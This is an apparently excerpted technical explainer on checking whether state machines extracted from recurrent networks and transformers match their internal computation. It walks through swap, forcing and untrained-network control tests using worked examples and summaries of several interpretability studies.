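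- **Baselines:** the fidelity of the best constant answer and of a memoryless tree of similar size.
- **Sources of error:** the purity and number of the states, and one-step agreement next to the score of a rule that never changes state.
- **Timing:** fidelity at the steps where the network changes its answer, and at each position in the sequence, including positions beyond the training length.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the share of hidden vectors that fit no state, and fidelity on real data from another place or period.
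- **Counterexamples:** the disagreements that a deliberate search found, with the region and time it covered. If random testing found none, the report should give the upper limit on disagreement that the sample size supports.
- **Control policies:** reward and agreement on actions as separate figures.

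## Testing whether the surrogate matches the network's internal computation

A surrogate can match a network's outputs even if the two compute them differently. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained GRUs, LSTMs and transformers on a counting task. Each model read some items and a trigger symbol, then had to produce one response per item. All the models they analysed were over 99% accurate. In one version of the task, the recurrent networks kept a count that rose with each item and fell with each response. The transformers kept no count and recomputed the total from the earlier symbols at every step. A surrogate that counts up and then down would have high fidelity to both, but would correctly describe only the recurrent networks' computation.

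To say that a network "is in" the concept "occupied", a researcher therefore needs evidence about the hidden vectors as well as the outputs. Three tests can provide it:

- In a swap test, the researcher takes two sequences that are in the same machine state, replaces the hidden vector of one with that of the other, and continues with the original later inputs. The later outputs should stay the same.
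- In a forcing test, the researcher replaces the hidden vector with the centre of a different machine state. The later outputs should be those that the machine gives from that state.
- In a control test, the researcher repeats the analysis on an untrained network, or on the trained network with shuffled state labels. The real states should do clearly better.

These swaps are also called interchange interventions. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) made the same swap in a language model and in a simpler model of it, then checked whether the results agreed.

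### A swap test on two states

In this invented example, the hidden state is a single number, and the input is 1 if the light is on and 0 if it is off:

h_t = 0.8 h_{t-1} + 0.2 x_t

The network outputs 1 ("occupied") if h_t is at least 0.5, and 0 ("empty") otherwise. The surrogate has two states with the same names and the same boundary. After a long bright spell the hidden number is 0.95, and then the light goes off for three steps. The table shows what happens with the original number and with three replacements.

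| Hidden number | Machine state | Next three hidden numbers | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (original) | occupied | 0.76, 0.61, 0.49 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.90 | occupied | 0.72, 0.58, 0.46 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 0.55 | occupied | 0.44, 0.35, 0.28 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.10 | empty | 0.08, 0.06, 0.05 | 0, 0, 0 |

Swapping in 0.90 changes no outputs, as expected. Although 0.55 also belongs to "occupied", swapping it in changes two outputs, as many as swapping in a value from "empty" does. The network's memory reflects how long the light has been on, which the surrogate's state does not record. Splitting "occupied" at 0.625 would help, because any value below that becomes "empty" at the first dark reading.

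A researcher would repeat this for many pairs and compare the average change when the replacement comes from the same state with the average change when it comes from a different state. The first average should be close to zero and the second much larger.

A weakness of forcing is that it can set the network to a value it never reaches on its own. In the example, if half the vectors in "occupied" were near 0.55 and half near 0.95, the centre would be 0.75. From there, three dark readings would give the outputs 1, 0, 0, which match neither group's outputs.

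In a recurrent network, later outputs depend on the past only through the hidden vector, so swapping the whole vector from sequence b into sequence a gives the same outputs as running the network on the start of b followed by the rest of a. A full swap therefore tests behaviour on spliced sequences and requires no access to the network's internals, though it is a much more thorough test than ordinary fidelity. Replacing only part of the vector, or forcing it to a centre that no sequence reaches, intervenes inside the network.

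Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built a purely behavioural version of the test. It uses the Myhill-Nerode theorem, under which two sequences share a state only if they allow the same continuations. They applied it to transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. The models proposed a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time, but their continuations implied a map with impossible streets, and their route planning broke down when detours were added.

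Checking only the next output can miss such faults. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each. A model that picks a column at random, without using the board state, makes a valid move in over 99% of states. A swap test should therefore compare several later outputs.

### Clusters that exist before training

Kolen had observed that hidden vectors form clusters even in untrained networks. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková explain why in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Researchers usually start training from small random weights, which bring any two hidden vectors closer together when both are updated with the same input. Differences from earlier inputs soon fade, so sequences with the same recent inputs produce nearby hidden vectors, which k-means groups into clusters.

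These clusters are meaningful because they record recent history, but the network didn't learn them. To measure how much training adds, Tiňo and colleagues clustered the hidden vectors of Elman networks with 16 recurrent units before and after training, then predicted the next symbol from the cluster alone. On their scale, perfect prediction scores 0 and guessing evenly among the four symbols scores 1.

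| Data | Clusters from untrained networks | Clusters from trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements of a laser | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Nested language | 0.68 | 0.51 |

The untrained networks provided about 97% of the improvement over guessing on the laser data and about two-thirds on the nested language, where each symbol in the second half of a string must match one in the first half.

The room-occupancy data may be closer to the laser data. An untrained LSTM would probably also group moments with similar recent light readings, and these readings predict occupancy well. Clusters matching "empty" and "occupied" might therefore exist before training, so claiming that the network learned these concepts requires checking whether an untrained network already has those clusters.

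### Markovian Circuit Tracing

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) combined the three tests in a small study where the true states were known. He trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with four states. Such a model moves between states with fixed probabilities and, at each step, emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the state. He kept the transition probabilities the same but varied how clearly the six symbols revealed the state. For example, the first state emitted its most common symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium one and 0.24 in the hard one.

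He trained five networks on each version, and all 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as possible. He then grouped their internal vectors into four clusters with k-means and used labelled sequences to match the clusters to the true states. Finally, he counted transitions between clusters on new sequences. The table shows how far the resulting transition probabilities were from the true ones, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.

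| States | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to observe | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard to observe | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

When the states were easy to observe, the trained networks did much better than the shuffled and random labels. But the untrained networks did almost as well, so the recovered transitions are not evidence that the networks learned anything. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version, where it did so for all five networks. In the hard version, the clusters were no better than random labels. The pattern was similar with a second set of transition probabilities, although that set had no untrained control.

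Decoding had the same problem. In the easy version, a linear decoder recovered an ideal observer's beliefs about the current state from the trained networks with an R² of 0.925, but it did about as well on untrained ones.

For the swap test, Abdullah X replaced a vector in one layer and measured how much the network's prediction changed. For the forcing test, he inserted a cluster's centre and measured the distance between the prediction and the true symbol probabilities for the target state. All the figures are KL divergences:

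| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after a swap from the same state | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Change after a swap from another state | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |
| Distance from target, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.0393 |
| Distance from target, correct centre | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from target, wrong centre | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

A swap from another state changed the prediction 27 times as much as a swap from the same state in the easy version, 11 times as much in the medium version and three times as much in the hard version. The changes in the hard version were tiny partly because its four states emit nearly the same symbols, so no swap could change the prediction much. Forcing is more informative for the hard version, and there the wrong centre worked as well as the correct one.

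Forcing succeeded only partly, even in the easy version, where the correct centre removed about 59% of the distance to the target. The networks' predictions moved towards those of the target state but did not match them.

The swap results also need a stricter control. Because k-means groups nearby vectors, and almost any network gives similar outputs for nearby vectors, swaps within a cluster should change the output less than swaps between clusters even if the clusters don't correspond to anything in the network's computation. Choosing within-cluster and between-cluster replacements at equal distances from the original vector would remove this difference in distance. The study reports controls with untrained networks for the transitions but not for the swaps.

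The untrained control tests whether training created the states, and the swaps test whether the trained network's outputs depend on them. A network could use states it already had before training, which may be what happened in the easy version.

Abdullah X supplied the correct number of states, needed true labels to match the clusters, and tested one layer. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can still attend to earlier symbols after a swap, so replacing one vector doesn't replace its whole memory.

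### Swaps and forcing in recurrent networks

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, ran two similar tests on Elman networks with 20 units. In the first, they started a network from different hidden vectors in the same cluster and gave it the same symbol. It always moved to the same next cluster, so the vectors were interchangeable for that step. In the second, they started the network near a cluster and added random noise to its hidden vector. Within a few steps, the vector returned to the centres of the clusters that the correct state machine would visit.

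The networks were trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, and they also stayed 100% accurate on strings of a million. This is some of the best evidence that a recurrent network can work like a state machine. However, Oliva and Lago-Fernández added noise during training to push each unit towards its extreme values, so the result may not extend to networks trained in the usual way.

A kind of forcing, in which the hidden state is set only at the start of a run, also affects some control policies. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that recurrent policies typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, but only about 50 when they started with a hidden state from a run that had already settled. The benefit remained when all but certain directions of the hidden state were randomised, and disappeared when those directions were randomised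 instead. This shows that the information was in those directions, but not that it was stored as discrete states.

Grant and colleagues tried to swap the count alone, leaving the rest of the hidden vector in place. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but swapping both produced the expected behaviour in only 40% of cases. They therefore searched for a rotation Q of the hidden space that would separate the count from everything else, and swapped in the rotated space:

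h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 − D) Q h_a + D Q h_b]

Here D selects the rotated dimensions that carry the count, so h_new has the count from sequence b and everything else from sequence a. This worked much better, but the swaps failed more often for larger counts and for bigger differences between the two counts. That wouldn't happen if the network stored the count as a cleanly discrete value.

For one version of the task, rotations weren't enough, so the researchers allowed more flexible linear changes of coordinates. Swaps in GRUs then succeeded over 95% of the time, both for a program with a single count that goes up and down and for a program with two counts that both go up. The single count is the difference between the two, so the same hidden vectors can support either description. Passing a swap test therefore doesn't prove that a particular machine is the right one, especially if the researcher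 has searched for coordinates that make it pass.

### Discrete outputs from a continuous orbit

A network can imitate a process with discrete states without having a separate fixed point for each state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks, with only random noise as input, to produce the same kind of output as several hidden Markov models. The networks' outputs closely matched those of the hidden Markov models in how often each symbol appeared and how often one symbol followed another.

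One might expect a network copying a two-state model to have two stable points, with noise knocking it from one to the other. Without noise, however, every network settled at a single point. With noise, the hidden vector travelled around a closed loop with three kinds of region:

- In the slow regions, which Torre and colleagues call clusters, the vector lingered for more than eight steps on average before the most likely output changed. Each cluster had its own output probabilities.
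- In the "kick-zones" next to them, a little noise could push the vector out.
- In the transition regions, the vector moved quickly and almost predictably to the next cluster.

In a network that copied a two-state model, two groups of three units, called "kick neurons", triggered the moves between clusters. Larger groups of units accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons. To test this, Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, and the network stayed trapped in its current cluster. When they doubled the kick neurons' activity, the network overshot the other cluster. Removing the noise from the units that drove the kick neurons also trapped the network, but it kept switching when they removed the noise from other units.

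A two-state machine extracted from this network would describe much of it correctly. Its states would correspond to real slow regions with different outputs, and its transition probabilities would give the average rate of switching. For models whose states all connect to one another, the networks formed several loops between pairs of slow regions, so a machine with more states could also summarize those networks fairly.

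The state machine would probably get the timing of switches wrong. In the two-state model that the network copied, the probability of leaving a state is 5% at every step, but the network's probability of leaving depends on how close its hidden vector is to the kick-zone. Replacing one hidden vector with another from the same cluster might therefore leave the next output unchanged but make the next switch happen earlier or later. The machine would also not show that the network settles at a single point when the noise stops, and nothing in it corresponds to the kick neurons.

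The number of states could also be misleading. When Torre and colleagues used chains of three, four or five states, the networks formed no additional slow regions. They produced the finer differences in output by changing the output layer's readout of the loop. Running k-means with k = 5 would still return five clusters, and a researcher who knew the original model might label all five as states.

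These networks had to generate random behaviour from noise. The room-occupancy and hospital networks respond to data instead, so there is no particular reason to expect the same loops in them. But the study shows that a state machine can describe a network's mechanism poorly even when the output statistics are good and the clusters are well separated.

### The "dead salmon" argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks can produce false positives, as a standard analysis of brain scans did in 2009. Neuroscientists had put a dead salmon in a scanner and shown it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance results. In the paper's example from AI, a simple classifier could predict whether film reviews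 were positive from the activity of a language model with random weights.

The paper proposes treating every explanation as a surrogate estimated from limited data. A researcher first chooses a set of questions about the network, a class of allowed explanations and a measure of error. The quality of an explanation e is its average error over the questions:

L(e) = E_q[D(q(network), S_e(q))]

Here q(network) is the true answer to question q, S_e(q) is the answer the explanation gives, and D is the error between them. For the hospital machine, the questions could be the network's outputs for test patients, and the allowed explanations could be three-state machines with small trees. If D counts disagreements, L is 1 minus the fidelity. Adding swaps to the questions makes L a stricter test, and a machine with high fidelity might do badly on it.

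A more serious problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations may have the same lowest error. More data can't settle the choice if the questions don't distinguish them, as with the two counting programs. In that case, the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. A researcher can narrow the set by asking more varied questions or allowing fewer kinds of explanation, but preferring simpler explanations doesn't always leave only one.

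The paper also recommends uncertainty estimates and comparisons with null networks, such as copies with random weights. These needn't take much computation. If a surrogate scores higher on the trained network than on all 20 randomised copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. For state machines, the researcher should repeat the clustering and tree-fitting for each copy. Otherwise the comparison wouldn't account for the method's ability to find patterns even in random networks.

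Beating a random network is a sound minimum requirement but, as the paper acknowledges, a weak test. It shows that the trained network differs from an untrained one, but the named states might still explain that difference incorrectly.

### When matching the outputs is enough

Some uses of a surrogate don't require any claim about the network's internals. If a company runs the extracted machine instead of the network, only the machine's behaviour matters. If a surrogate helps to find mistakes, the user can confirm each one by running the network, as Weiss and colleagues did with email addresses that lacked an @ sign. If a surrogate is used to forecast the network's outputs on familiar kinds of input, a good fidelity score on such inputs is enough.

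*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts both exploratory work that produces hypotheses for later testing and studies of what people understand from an explanation. It less readily exempts explanations that people judge by their usefulness, since a result that looks useful may also need a null comparison. For the forecasting surrogate, the constant answer and the memoryless tree would serve as null comparisons.

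A stronger argument for behavioural evidence applies when a minimised state machine agrees with a recurrent network on every possible sequence. Any two of the machine's states lead to different outputs for some continuation of the input, so the network's hidden vectors must differ between them. The hidden vector therefore determines the machine state, whatever mechanism the network uses. But this doesn't show that the vectors for each state lie close together or that the network handles them as a unit. A fidelity of 87.5% on selected patients is also far from the complete agreement the argument requires.

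Internal tests are necessary when someone plans to change the network or relies on the path through the states. An engineer who wants to stop the room-occupancy network from depending on light can't assume that editing the vectors in the "occupied" state will do it. A doctor who relies on the path "healthy, uncertain, sick" needs to know that the network's hidden vectors follow that path and that replacing one "uncertain" vector with another leaves the later predictions much the same.
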